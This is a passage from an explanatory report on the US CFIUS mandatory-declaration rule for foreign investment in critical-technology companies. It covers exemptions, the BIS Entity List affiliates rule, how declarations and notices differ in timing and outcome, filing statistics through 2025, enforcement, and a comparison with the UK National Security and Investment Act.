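Commenters asked what "eligible" for an exception meant when no export was planned. The Treasury answered that a company must have met all the EAR's pre-export requirements, but need not keep the records or send the reports required afterward. It also excused companies from STA's requirement to send the investor the product's classification number. It did not mention the written statement that STA usually requires from the recipient before a shipment, so cautious parties may want to obtain one.

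### Investors who do not have to file

Excepted investors are exempt from the mandatory declaration even if the company would need a license to export to them. They have close ties to a foreign state that CFIUS has approved. The Treasury's first list of approved states, in 2020, consisted of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The investor's headquarters, directors and larger shareholders must also meet conditions, so a British company does not qualify automatically.

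Sullivan & Cromwell's *Final CFIUS Regulations Are Effective Today* explains that a non-controlling stake held by an excepted investor is not a covered investment, the category of such stakes that CFIUS can review. If the investor acquires control, CFIUS can still review the deal, but the export-controlled technology rule does not require the parties to file. An investor that loses its excepted status after the deal does not become liable for not having filed, though CFIUS may gain the power to review the stake.

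A foreign fund is exempt if it is managed exclusively by a general partner that either is not a foreign person or is ultimately controlled exclusively by US nationals. Foreign limited partners may sit on the fund's advisory committee, but the committee must not control investment decisions, and those partners must not otherwise control the fund.

The fund's exemption does not cover a limited partner who gets extra access to the company. In the Treasury's Example 3, an exempt fund buys 10 percent of a critical technology company and appoints a director. One of its foreign limited partners also receives access to the company's unpublished technical information. The fund does not have to file for its own investment, but the limited partner's indirect investment needs a declaration.

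The technology route also exempts a foreign investor that holds its stake solely through a company with a US facility security clearance and an approved agreement to limit foreign influence, such as a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. The Defense Department or another security agency already supervises such a company. The remaining exemption covers acquiring control of a certified US airline.

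State-backed investors can rely on only some of these exemptions. The foreign-government route has its own exemptions for US-managed funds and airlines, and it does not apply to investors backed by an excepted foreign state. It has no exemption for license exceptions or security agreements, so the parties may have to file even if every product the company makes could be exported to the investor's country without a license.

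### Owners on the Entity List

Since the parties treat each person as an end user, they also have to check the lists of people and organizations that face license requirements because of who they are. The most important is BIS's Entity List. Treasury noted in its September 2020 rule that listed parties face license requirements and limits on license exceptions beyond those that apply to their countries.

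Suppose Corporation A has no owner from Country G but is itself on the Entity List. If its listing covers Corporation Y's technology, exporting that technology to Corporation A would require a license, so the parties must file, even though other buyers in Country F could receive it without one. The same is true if a listed company owns 25 percent of Corporation A. STA would not help because exporters cannot use it in place of a license that BIS requires because of the end user.

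In September 2025, BIS tried to extend these restrictions to companies that listed parties own. Until then, the restrictions did not cover a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company unless BIS listed it too, and BIS worried that listed companies could set up new subsidiaries to avoid them. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the affiliates rule, automatically applies the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties.

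In BIS's example, two listed companies own 35 percent and 15 percent of a third company. The third company becomes subject to the stricter of its owners' two sets of restrictions, and so does any foreign company in which it holds 50 percent. An exporter who knows that a listed party has a stake but does not know its size must find out, obtain a license or find an applicable exception before going ahead. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* adds that the rule is based on ownership, so it does not cover companies that a listed party controls only through board seats or management rights.

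The affiliates rule is not in force as of early December 2026. BIS (2025) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027. The dates follow a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare-earth exports in return, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule will return in January unless BIS repeals it or extends the suspension again.

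The return of the 50 percent rule would probably change few CFIUS filings. The parties already have to test any owner with at least 25 percent of the buyer's votes, so a listed company with a 50 percent voting stake triggers the filing duty today. The rule could matter when several unrelated listed companies, not backed by the same government, each own 20 percent of the buyer. CFIUS would not group them, so none would reach 25 percent, but three of them would together own 60 percent, which would make the buyer itself subject to Entity List restrictions.

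The two rules might also treat funds differently. A listed company that supplies most of a fund's money but has no stake in the general partner does not count under CFIUS's 25 percent rule, but it might count as an owner under the affiliates rule. These effects are inferences from the wording of the rules, which the agencies may read differently.

### Where the parties go wrong

The CFIUS test covers any critical technology that a company develops or tests for its own use, not just the products it sells abroad. Exporters usually classify only what they expect to ship, so technology used internally is easy to miss. For example, a company that sells an unlisted medical device may have built a listed instrument to test it. Cooley warns investors not to accept a company's statements about its classifications at face value, because products change and an old classification may no longer fit. Two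 companies with similar products can also reach different classifications.

A formal government ruling can take weeks or months, and a financing round may not last that long. According to Cooley, the rules impose strict liability, so an honest mistake is no defense against a fine.

The regulation contains an outdated example that can mislead readers. In Example 1, the four percent purchase with a board observer mentioned earlier, the parties need not file because the manufacturer does not design its product specifically for one of the industries on the old list. The Treasury deleted that list in 2020, but the example was still in the eCFR in August 2026. Under the current test, the answer depends on whether the manufacturer would need a license to export to the investor or the investor's large owners.

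Parties also overlook owners further up the chain. A fund manager in Paris may know its own partners but not who owns 30 percent of the company that owns the general partner, and that person's nationality can decide whether the parties must file. Cooley advises investors to identify these owners during due diligence, even if they don't plan to share the target's technology with them.

Limited partners usually do not count toward the 25 percent, but CFIUS may ask about them once the parties file. According to Covington (2023), another law firm, an investor has three days to answer such questions if the parties filed a notice and two if they filed a declaration. Covington suggests warning limited partners before filing, because a delay or refusal could make CFIUS view the investor less favorably.

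The answer for a given country can also change quickly. On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for advanced computing items, with some exclusions, going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The rule took effect the day BIS published it. A Singaporean investor that wants a board seat at a US designer of such chips may now have to file, though it would not have had to a month earlier. Signing before the change might not have helped, because the signing date fixes only whether the technology is critical.

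People with more than one nationality pose a different difficulty, because the parties must use the "nationality or nationalities" that matter under the relevant export rules, and those rules differ. Under the EAR, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. Under the ITAR, every country where the person has held citizenship counts, as does any country of current permanent residency.

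Suppose that the 25 percent owner in Example 4 was born a citizen of Country G and later became a citizen of Country F. Corporation Y's technology is on the Commerce list, so the parties test Country F, the more recent citizenship, and need not file. If the order were reversed, they would have to file. For a munitions maker, the order makes little difference, because the company would need State Department approval for almost any foreign nationality. The owner's current passport may not be enough to determine whether a filing is required, so the parties should ask when the owner acquired each citizenship and where the owner has permanent residency.

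## The declaration and its 30 days

Parties who must file can choose between a declaration and a notice. Their choice affects how much they disclose, whether they pay a fee and how CFIUS can respond.

### What goes into a declaration

The parties fill in the declaration on the Treasury's online filing system. Under the 2020 rules in the Federal Register, they describe the deal's purpose and structure, its total value, the sources of financing, the expected closing date and the investor's share of the votes. They attach the agreement. They also state whether the investor will get unpublished technical information, a board or observer seat, a say in decisions about critical technology, or any right that could give it control.

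The US company lists the location of every site it operates, its critical technologies with their ECCNs, and its government contracts from the past three years. It also states whether it has had any classified contracts or any funding from the Defense or Energy Departments in the past five years.

The investor supplies charts showing ownership before and after the deal and discloses any foreign government's stake. If its ultimate parent is a public company, the charts name every shareholder with more than 5 percent. The parties therefore disclose some owners whose stakes are far too small to matter under the license test.

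The form is short, but the charts, contract lists and agreement can make the filing much longer. According to CFIUS, the Treasury may reject a declaration that puts everything in attachments. An officer of each party must certify that the information is accurate and complete, under penalty of the federal law on false statements.

The parties can also stipulate that CFIUS has the power to review the deal, which may speed up the assessment, but they then give up the right to dispute that power later. CFIUS does not read draft declarations or advise parties on whether a deal falls under its rules, so parties unsure of their answer to the license test cannot check it with the Committee first.

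### When parties choose a notice

A notice takes longer to prepare and gives CFIUS more options. The table draws on guidance from CFIUS on choosing between the two.

| | Declaration | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS's time to answer | 30 days | 45 days, plus up to 45 for an investigation |
| Filing fee | None | Usually one, based on the deal's value |
| Drafts | CFIUS does not read them | CFIUS encourages them and comments on them |
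| Parties' time to answer questions | Two business days | Three business days |
| How it can end | Clearance, a request for a notice, no conclusion, or a review that CFIUS opens itself | Clearance with or without conditions, withdrawal, or referral to the President |

In a notice, the parties also estimate the US company's market share, name its direct competitors, describe its cybersecurity plan and submit any side agreements. They provide personal details of the foreign buyer's directors, officers and larger owners. For any controlled product without an official classification, they must explain who classified it and how. In a declaration, they only have to list the products' ECCNs, so the Committee has less information to check whether a company has misread the control list.

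Parties who expect CFIUS to ask for conditions have a strong reason to start with a notice, because a declaration cannot end in a mitigation agreement. Steptoe, a law firm, also considers declarations less suitable for deals with complex ownership, extensive foreign government interests, sensitive personal data, government contracts or critical technologies. Every deal that must be filed on the technology route involves critical technologies, so each meets at least one of Steptoe's criteria for avoiding a declaration.

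Chinese investors rarely file declarations. The law firm HSF Kramer counts 92 notices and nine declarations from them between 2023 and 2025, and attributes the difference to the close scrutiny that investors expect CFIUS to give Chinese deals. Japanese investors filed 62 notices and 45 declarations in the same period. The Chinese notice count includes deals that the parties withdrew and refiled, so it overstates the number of separate deals.

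A notice is also more likely to end in clearance. CFIUS reports that from 2022 to 2024 it cleared 95 percent of deals filed as notices (13 percent of them subject to conditions) and 70 percent of deals filed as declarations. CFIUS has more time and information when it reviews a notice, and can use conditions to resolve a problem. With a declaration, it often has to ask for a notice before it can do the same, so the lower clearance rate does not show that deals filed as declarations were riskier.

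### When the 30 days start

The parties must file at least 30 days before closing, and postponing the investor's rights does not extend the deadline. The Treasury Department gives the example of a company that acquires 25 percent of another on July 1 but agrees not to exercise control until CFIUS has finished its review. The deal still counts as closing on July 1, so any required declaration is due by June 1.

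After the parties submit a declaration, a Treasury official called the Staff Chairperson checks that it is complete, accepts it and sends it to the member agencies. CFIUS's own 30-day assessment begins only then, under the rule reprinted in FindLaw's *Beginning of 30–day assessment period*. If the thirtieth day falls on a weekend or holiday, CFIUS has until the next business day.

CFIUS reports that it took an average of 6.87 days to accept a declaration in 2025, not counting days when government funding had lapsed. The parties' waiting period runs from submission, as the Treasury confirmed in response to a comment in 2020. Parties that file exactly 30 days before their planned closing date can therefore expect CFIUS's answer about a week after that date.

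The parties can lose the time they have already waited. CFIUS can reject a declaration if it is incomplete, if the deal changes materially, if new information contradicts it, or if the parties take more than two business days to answer a question without getting an extension. If CFIUS rejects a declaration, or the parties withdraw a required filing and submit it again, they must wait 30 days from the date they resubmit unless the Staff Chairperson agrees in writing to an earlier closing. However, CFIUS rejected only two of the 925 declarations filed from 2018 to 2025.

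### The four answers

At the end of the assessment, CFIUS must give one of the four answers listed in FindLaw's *Committee actions*, a reprint of the regulation.

CFIUS can tell the parties that it has concluded all action, which clears the deal. They get the safe harbor and may close immediately, even if 30 days have not passed since they filed.

CFIUS can say that it is unable to conclude action on the basis of the declaration, which lawyers call a "shrug". The parties may then close immediately, but they have no safe harbor, so CFIUS can review the deal later. If they want certainty, they can file a notice. They cannot submit a second declaration for the same deal without permission.

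If CFIUS has reason to believe that the deal may raise national security considerations, it can ask the parties to file a notice. This request gives them neither the safe harbor nor permission to close early.

Finally, CFIUS can open a review itself, without a further filing from the parties. It did not do so for any of the 925 declarations.

### Closing without clearance

The rule imposes a waiting period but does not require approval. The parties may lawfully close once 30 days have passed since filing, even if CFIUS has asked for a notice, unless the Committee or the President has ordered them not to. This follows from the wording of paragraphs (g) to (i) of the mandatory declaration rule in the eCFR.

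Paragraph (g) requires the parties to file 30 days before closing, but it does not require them to have an answer from CFIUS before they close. Paragraph (h) lets them close sooner if CFIUS clears the deal or says that it cannot conclude action on the basis of the declaration. It does not let them close sooner if CFIUS requests a notice. But paragraph (h) is only an exception to the 30-day wait, so this omission does not require parties who have already waited 30 days to wait for CFIUS to review the notice. Paragraph (i) restarts the wait only after a rejection or withdrawal. Section 800.407 allows CFIUS to "request" a notice, and nothing in that section forbids the parties to close in the meantime.

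The same reading applies when parties choose a notice from the start. They must file it 30 days before closing, but the first stage of the review lasts 45 days, so the rule would let them close while CFIUS was still reviewing the deal.

Closing at that point carries serious risks, because CFIUS has just told the parties that the deal may raise national security considerations, and they have no safe harbor. A senior official at a member agency can file a notice in the parties' place, and the review can end with the President ordering the investor to sell. CFIUS can also stop a closing while it reviews a deal, as it did with F-star Therapeutics, a biotechnology company based in Britain and the United States.

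In June 2022, F-star agreed to a takeover by invoX, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Sino Biopharm. On December 20, the parties changed the merger agreement so that they could close without CFIUS clearance, provided they had received no word of actual or threatened action to stop the deal, according to a company filing quoted by TipRanks. They planned to close on December 30. At 12:05 a.m. on December 29, CFIUS issued an interim order preventing the closing (F-star Therapeutics, *CFIUS Issues Interim Order Preventing Closing of Pending Merger with invoX Pharma*, 2022).

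The order gave the Committee time to continue its review and was not a final decision, although FDAnews' *U.S. Interagency Committee Places Hold on invoX Acquisition of F-Star* (2023) said CFIUS had "blocked" the merger. On March 7, 2023, F-star Therapeutics (2023) announced that CFIUS had cleared the merger.

CFIUS has to act to stop a deal from closing, so a delay by the Committee does not by itself hold up the parties. If deals could not close until the Committee approved them, a slow or understaffed Committee would hold up every deal. Anyone adapting the rule for AI models would have to choose between these two arrangements.

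### Two deals, day by day

Suppose a German company agrees to buy the maker of the 6-watt transistor described earlier, and another foreign buyer, whose owners are harder to trace, agrees to buy a similar company. The parties to both deals submit declarations on June 1, 2026. The table uses CFIUS's average processing times for 2025, rounded to whole days. It allows the parties to the second deal three weeks to draft a notice and a week to revise it after CFIUS comments. Day 1 is the day CFIUS accepts a filing, which is how the Treasury counts days for notices.

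| Date in 2026 | German buyer | Other buyer |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Parties submit a declaration | Parties submit a declaration |
| June 8 | CFIUS accepts it and the 30-day assessment starts | CFIUS accepts it and the 30-day assessment starts |
| July 1 | The 30-day wait ends and the parties may close | The 30-day wait ends and the parties may close |
| July 7 | CFIUS clears the deal | CFIUS asks for a notice |
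| July 28 | | Parties submit a draft notice |
| August 4 | | CFIUS comments on the draft |
| August 11 | | Parties submit the formal notice |
| August 14 | | CFIUS accepts it and the 45-day review starts |
| September 28 | | The review ends, and CFIUS clears the deal or opens an investigation |
| November 12 | | The investigation ends |

Both buyers may close from July 1, but the German buyer has good reason to wait until July 7 for the safe harbor. If the other buyer waits for clearance, it will get an answer 119 days after first filing, or 164 days if CFIUS investigates. CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices it accepted in 2025, so the longer wait is slightly more likely. If the case goes to the President, the decision is due by November 27.

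The second buyer would have saved about five weeks by starting with a notice, since it would have had to draft one anyway. Pillsbury, another law firm, recommends considering a notice from the start when a deal is higher-risk. CFIUS cannot ask parties to withdraw and refile a declaration just to gain time. Parties to notices, however, often withdraw and refile while they negotiate conditions, and in 2025 they withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51.

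### How declarations have ended since 2018

The counts in this table come from CFIUS, and the percentages are calculated from them. Some rows do not add up to the total because the table omits five declarations that the parties withdrew and two that CFIUS rejected.

| Year | Declarations | Cleared | Asked for a notice | Unable to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 2 (10%) | 5 (25%) | 12 (60%) |
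| 2019 | 94 | 35 (37%) | 26 (28%) | 32 (34%) |
| 2020 | 126 | 81 (64%) | 28 (22%) | 16 (13%) |
| 2021 | 164 | 120 (73%) | 30 (18%) | 12 (7%) |
| 2022 | 154 | 90 (58%) | 50 (32%) | 14 (9%) |
| 2023 | 109 | 83 (76%) | 20 (18%) | 6 (6%) |
| 2024 | 116 | 91 (78%) | 17 (15%) | 7 (6%) |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 (66%) | 36 (26%) | 11 (8%) |
| All years | 925 | 594 (64%) | 214 (23%) | 110 (12%) |

In the pilot years of 2018 and 2019, CFIUS often could not reach a conclusion on a declaration within 30 days. The share of declarations that ended without a conclusion then fell quickly and has stayed below 10 percent since 2021.

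The clearance rate fell from 78 percent in 2024 to 66 percent in 2025. Parties filed 24 more declarations, but the number of clearances hardly changed. Requests for a notice rose by 19, and "shrugs," in which CFIUS tells the parties it cannot reach a decision based on the declaration, rose by four.

Law firms offer several explanations. National Law Review suggests parties may have filed declarations for deals that needed a notice, or CFIUS may have become less willing to clear a deal on the short form. HSF Kramer also thinks CFIUS may have become more selective, but adds that a shortage of resources and disruption from the government shutdown may have contributed, even after funding resumed. Pillsbury reads the figures as a sign that the declaration route "may be narrowing".

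The mix of investors changed, which gives some support to the idea that parties filed less suitable deals. Declarations from Singapore, South Korea and India rose from nine in 2024 to 30 in 2025, while those from Canada fell from 11 to nine. CFIUS's annual report does not break down outcomes by country, so it does not show whether the new filings were the ones that failed to clear. It also does not break them down by month, which might show an effect from the shutdown in October and November, or separate the 51 mandatory declarations of 2025 from the voluntary ones.

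A one-year fall in the clearance rate is also weak evidence of a trend. The rate was lower in 2022 than in 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *8 Key Takeaways From the CFIUS 2022 Annual Report* noted that requests for a notice had reached their highest share since declarations began. The clearance rate recovered in 2023. CFIUS cleared 69 percent of declarations from 2020 to 2025, so 2025 was slightly below average and 2023 and 2024 were well above it.

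### A full 30 days, not counting shutdowns

CFIUS took a median of 30.0 days and an average of 30.1 to assess a declaration in 2025. The average can exceed the 30-day limit because some deadlines fall on weekends or holidays. The Committee evidently uses the whole period for nearly every deal, including those it clears. The parties also wait about a week after filing before the assessment starts.

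Notices follow a similar pattern. Cases that CFIUS closed in the first stage took a median of 45.0 days, and those that went to investigation took a median of 91.0 days, about the maximum for both stages together. Even parties with an easy case cannot count on an early answer.

These figures leave out the days when government funding lapsed. The law pauses CFIUS's deadlines during a lapse, and three lapses affected cases filed in 2025. All agencies lost funding from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The Treasury and several other CFIUS members lost it again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Parts of the Department of Homeland Security lost it from February 14 to April 30, and although this lapse affected only one member department, it paused deadlines for the whole Committee for 76 days. Together, the three lapses paused deadlines for more than 120 days.

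If parties submitted a declaration on September 8, 2025, and CFIUS accepted it on September 15, CFIUS's answer would normally have been due on October 14. The lapse began after 16 days of the assessment, so the remaining 14 days would have started on November 13 and the answer would have been due on November 26. The parties would have waited 73 days from acceptance, but the official statistics would record 30. Parties who filed during the lapse also faced delays before CFIUS could accept their filings.

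The parties' own 30-day wait under the mandatory declaration rule has no exception for a funding lapse, so as worded it continues while the Committee's clock is stopped. The parties in this example could have closed on October 8, seven weeks before CFIUS had to answer and while many of the officials who might have objected were on furlough.

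## How well the trigger picks out the deals that matter

A good trigger makes parties report the deals that CFIUS needs to see and no others. Outsiders cannot measure this directly, because filings are confidential by law and CFIUS does not publish outcomes separately for mandatory and voluntary filings. The published counts and Britain's experience with a different trigger still help narrow down the answer.

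### Counting the compulsory filings

Parties state in each declaration whether the law required them to file it. In 2025, they described 51 of 140 declarations as mandatory, according to CFIUS. The table's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Mondaq's *Treasury Releases CFIUS 2023 Annual Report* and *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

| Year | Declarations | Compulsory | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
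| 2020 | 126 | 34 | 27% | CFIUS |
| 2021 | 164 | 47 | 29% | CFIUS |
| 2022 | 154 | 44 | 29% | CFIUS |
| 2023 | 109 | 36 | 33% | Mondaq |
| 2024 | 116 | 36 | 31% | Mondaq |
| 2025 | 140 | 51 | 36% | CFIUS |
| All six years | 809 | 248 | 31% | |

The true number of compulsory filings is higher because, as Jones Day's *CFIUS Annual Report Sheds Light on Key Transaction Review Trends* (2022) points out, the count leaves out parties who must file but submit a notice instead of a declaration. The omission could be large, since parties who expect trouble over a sensitive technology have good reason to start with a notice.

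The technology rule accounts for fewer mandatory declarations than the table suggests, because the count also includes the foreign-government route. For example, if a state-owned fund buys a large stake in a US port terminal, its declaration can count as mandatory even though the terminal has no listed technology. CFIUS does not publish separate figures for the two routes. It also relies on the parties to say whether a filing is mandatory, and some probably say it is to be safe.

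The figures for the pilot program suggest that the later rules narrowed the duty to file. Until February 13, 2020, parties could file a declaration only for deals within the pilot, which made filing compulsory, so practically all of the 94 declarations in 2019 were compulsory. That was twice the number of compulsory declarations in 2021. Investors from Canada and the United Kingdom filed 23 of the 94, and many investors from those countries became exempt in 2020. The move from industry codes to export licenses probably explains part of the remaining fall, but the pandemic and the end of the pilot's uncertain industry test may also have contributed.

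The Treasury had limited data when it estimated the rule's reach in 2020. Its final rule in the Federal Register cites government data showing that foreign investors acquired stakes of at least 10 percent in 832 US businesses in 2018, but the data did not identify which of them had critical technology. The 51 mandatory declarations of 2025 equal about 6 percent of that number, though the comparison is rough because the 832 excludes smaller stakes, which can also require a filing.

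### Who invests in listed technology

CFIUS reviewed 166 filings involving US critical technology companies in 2025, almost half of its 347 filings that year. It reported reviewing 150 in 2024, and the U.S. Treasury gives 153 for 2023. At least 115 of the 166 were not counted as mandatory declarations. These include voluntary filings, notices from parties who had to file, and deals that parties withdrew and refiled.

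The figure of 166 could be too high or too low. A single deal may appear three times if CFIUS asks for a notice after a declaration and the parties later refile that notice. The agencies can also miss companies, because they identify them by comparing CFIUS cases with their own records. Arms makers must register with the State Department, but the Commerce Department has no such register and looks for past license applications and classification requests. It could therefore miss a start-up that classified its own product and never applied for a license.

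CFIUS also breaks these filings down by the investor's home country. The table compares them with all filings from the same country, using notice counts from an alert by the law firm Wiley.

| Investor's home | All filings, 2025 | Filings involving critical technology | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 41 | 20 | 49% |
| China | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| France | 24 | 16 | 67% |
| Canada | 24 | 8 | 33% |
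| United Arab Emirates | 24 | 8 | 33% |

Chinese investors filed almost as often as Japanese investors, but far fewer of their filings involved critical technology. They may be avoiding companies with listed technology because they expect a refusal. If so, the small number is a sign that the controls work, and the prevented deals are not counted anywhere. Or they may file about companies without listed technology because they expect CFIUS to worry about personal data, location or government contracts. The published figures fit both explanations.

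The number of Chinese filings about critical technology also changes a lot from year to year, with seven in 2023, 16 in 2024 and eight in 2025. Because these numbers are small, a few withdrawn and refiled notices could account for much of the change.

The license test seems better than the old industry codes at finding the right kind of company. In 2025 the largest group of critical technology filings, 39 of 166, involved companies in professional, scientific and technical services, such as research laboratories and engineering firms. Nearly all of the old codes were for manufacturing, so the old test would probably have missed some of these companies.

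### Missed filings and fines

Before a deal closes, no official checks whether it needs a filing. The parties classify the technology, assess the investor and decide for themselves. Compliance therefore depends on how careful they are and how likely they think CFIUS is to discover a missed filing.

Under a Treasury rule that took effect on December 26, 2024, the maximum fine for missing a compulsory filing is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The fixed sum had been $250,000. The increase affects only deals worth less than $5 million, such as small investments in start-ups. If a foreign fund invests $2 million without making a compulsory filing, the maximum fine is now $5 million instead of $2 million.

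CFIUS reported no fines for missed filings through the end of 2025, although it formally found violations in each of the last three years.

| Year | Formal findings of a missed compulsory filing | Fines for missed filings | Fines for other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than one | None | 4 |
| 2024 | 1 | None | 5 |
| 2025 | 2 | None | None reported |

A&O Shearman's *CFIUS update* describes the 2023 findings as the first of their kind. According to White & Case's *CFIUS 2023 annual report shows decrease in filings*, CFIUS had announced only two fines for any reason before 2023, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The fines in 2023 and 2024 were for breaking mitigation agreements, except for one in 2024 for material misstatements in a notice.

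The Treasury explained its leniency in 2023 only by citing the facts and circumstances of each case. But those cases led it to clarify when a deal counts as complete, which suggests that some parties had misunderstood the deadline. White & Case describes a widely used arrangement called "springing rights", in which an investor paid for its shares immediately but received its board seat or other special rights later. This let the parties avoid a 30-day wait before the money changed hands. The Treasury's guidance ended the practice by treating the date of the share purchase as the closing date. It would have been harsh to fine the first investors caught using an arrangement that many lawyers had considered acceptable.

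CFIUS received its first voluntary self-disclosure of a possible missed filing in 2023 and has received more since, some of which it is still investigating. When the Treasury published the 2025 figures, it named the mandatory filing rules as an enforcement focus (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*). But the figures show no reported fines that year and about half as many visits to check on mitigation agreements as in 2024, which suggests a milder approach overall.

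The handful of findings is not a reliable measure of how many parties fail to file, because CFIUS can only make a finding about a deal it knows of, and a small investment in a private company may go unnoticed. A missed filing is perhaps most likely to be discovered when the company raises more money or sells itself, because the next investor's lawyers will ask about earlier foreign shareholders.

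### What the trigger does not reach

Some deals are sensitive for reasons unrelated to export controls. CFIUS also considers whether a US company supplies the government, whether a sensitive field has few alternative suppliers, whether the company holds personal data, and whether a property is near a military site. None of these factors makes a filing mandatory under the technology rule.

An export classification would not have identified the main problem in either of these deals. In 2020 the President ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to undo the U.S. part of its purchase of the video app musical.ly. The main concern with such an app is the data it holds on its users. In 2024 the President ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up a cryptocurrency mine next to a missile base in Wyoming. CFIUS had learned of that deal from a member of the public.

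The technology rule also misses sensitive companies whose products are on no list, which matters more because Commerce has been slow to add new technologies. The rule covers only investments, so it doesn't apply when a foreign company licenses the technology, hires the engineers or signs a research contract. CFIUS leaves such arrangements out of its yearly analysis of foreign acquisitions of critical technology. US intelligence agencies consider foreign governments "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to collect such technology, and they name cyber espionage as a persistent threat, which no change to the filing rule would address.

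The usual reply is that the trigger does not have to catch everything, because CFIUS can review any covered deal that nobody filed. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential unfiled deals, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. The cases it finds this way are among its most complex. The Treasury has also set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists, which could help CFIUS recognize sensitive technology that is not on a list.

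This reply is strong for takeovers but not for minority stakes in companies outside the TID categories, which CFIUS cannot review at all. The power to call in a deal can also come too late. A July 2025 order required the Chinese-owned company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, which it had bought in 2020. A forced sale ends the owner's access, but it cannot take back what the owner has already learned. When a company's main asset is know-how, a filing before closing therefore protects much more than an order years later.

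### Filings that may be unnecessary

Most investors in listed technology come from countries that cooperate with the United States. Japan, France, Israel and Germany together account for 64 entries in CFIUS's country list for 2025, compared with eight for China. CFIUS also clears most declarations. A critic could reasonably conclude that many of the deals the rule covers are harmless.

The clearances do not prove this, partly because the rate includes both voluntary and mandatory filings. A cleared filing may also have been useful, because CFIUS might not have known the deal was harmless until it saw who owned the investor. A company in a friendly country can have owners elsewhere. The intelligence agencies also say that countries with closer ties to the United States, too, have used cyber espionage to obtain its technology.

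A better measure would be how often mandatory filings lead to conditions or a refusal, compared with voluntary ones. If the rates were the same, the trigger would add little to what parties already report by choice. CFIUS has the data to make this comparison but does not publish it.

The government has two ways to reduce the burden on trusted investors. CFIUS can waive the foreign-government route if the investor shows that no government directs its investments and that it has cooperated with CFIUS before. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2020, 2021, 2024 or 2025. The Treasury also launched the Known Investor Pilot Program in 2025, which collects detailed information from investors before they have a deal to file. CFIUS describes the program as a fast track for investment from allies and partners. It should shorten reviews, but it does not remove the duty to file.

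The rule can cost a start-up money even when no filing is required, because the parties still have to classify the technology and trace the investor's owners to find that out. If this work cost $20,000, it would equal 1 percent of a $2 million investment but only 0.02 percent of a $100 million one.

The Treasury did not expect a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses. But its evidence was weakest for start-ups, because the investment data left out stakes below 10 percent, and a venture investor with a board seat can trigger a filing with a much smaller stake.

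If a foreign investor is not backed by a foreign government, a start-up can usually avoid a mandatory filing by offering a small stake with no board seat, no unpublished technical information and no say in decisions about its technology. This also removes the access that worries CFIUS, so in one sense the rule has worked without a filing. But the start-up may lose advice or contacts it wanted from the investor, and some investors will not put in money unless they get at least one of these rights.

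### Effects on foreign investment

We can't tell from the filing counts whether the rule has reduced investment. CFIUS received 249 filings in 2018, 440 in 2022 and 347 in 2025, but the number depends on the market for mergers as well as on the law. Since February 2020, parties have also been able to use the cheaper declaration to file voluntarily. An increase in filings could come from more foreign investment, more caution among lawyers or a wider duty to file.

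Researchers would need a comparison group. The pilot program offers one, because it covered critical technology companies with a tie to 27 industries and left others out. If, for example, foreign funding rounds fell from 100 to 80 a year in the listed industries (20 percent) and from 200 to 190 elsewhere (5 percent), a simple comparison would attribute a fall of 15 percentage points to the rule.

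That estimate would also include anything else that affected the listed industries more than others. Tariffs between the United States and China rose in the same period, and both governments had become more cautious about foreign ownership in many of those industries. FIRRMA also gave CFIUS new powers over non-controlling stakes in February 2020, just as the pilot ended and the pandemic began. An investor who pulled out in 2020 might have been reacting to the filing requirement, the wider review powers or the economy.

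The license test that took effect in October 2020 is harder to study. Outsiders usually cannot see a private company's export classifications, so they cannot tell which deals needed a filing. They could use the company's industry instead, but then they would be measuring the effect of working in a sensitive field instead of the effect of the filing requirement. Stricter export controls may require a company's foreign investors to file, but they also make it harder for the company to sell abroad. An investor may lose interest because the company's sales prospects have worsened, even if filing would have been easy.

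Databases of venture deals that record the amount invested but not the investor's rights also make the rule's effect harder to measure. If foreign investors respond to the rule by giving up board seats, the number of deals and the money invested might hardly change, so a study that counted only those would find little effect, even though the rule had changed what foreign investors could see and influence. A fall in foreign investment would not by itself prove that start-ups had become short of funds, because American investors might have replaced the money.

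### Britain's list of sectors

The United Kingdom also requires buyers to report some acquisitions before closing, but its trigger depends on what the company does, not on export licenses. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022, buyers must notify the government when they acquire certain stakes in companies that carry out specified activities in 17 sensitive sectors, including defence, energy, advanced materials and artificial intelligence. According to White & Case's *UK FDI*, regulations made in 2021 define those activities.

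| | US technology rule | UK rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the government lists | Mostly products and know-how under export controls | Activities in 17 sectors |
| Which buyers it covers | Foreign investors who would need a license, or whose large owners would | Buyers of any nationality, including British ones |
| Smallest stake | Any size, if it brings control or certain rights | Generally more than 25 percent of shares or votes |
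| Closing without approval | Lawful 30 days after filing, unless the government intervenes | The acquisition is legally void |
| Latest count | 51 compulsory declarations in 2025, on both US routes, plus an unpublished number of notices | 1,135 compulsory notifications in the year to March 2026 |

The UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 a year earlier, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Of these, 147 were voluntary, 42 were retrospective and the rest were compulsory. Britain receives many more compulsory notifications than the United States receives compulsory declarations, although its economy is about an eighth of the size. Some of the gap comes from the notices missing from the US count. Much of the rest probably arises because the UK rules also cover British buyers, who need no export license to own a British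 company and would never trigger a test like the American one.

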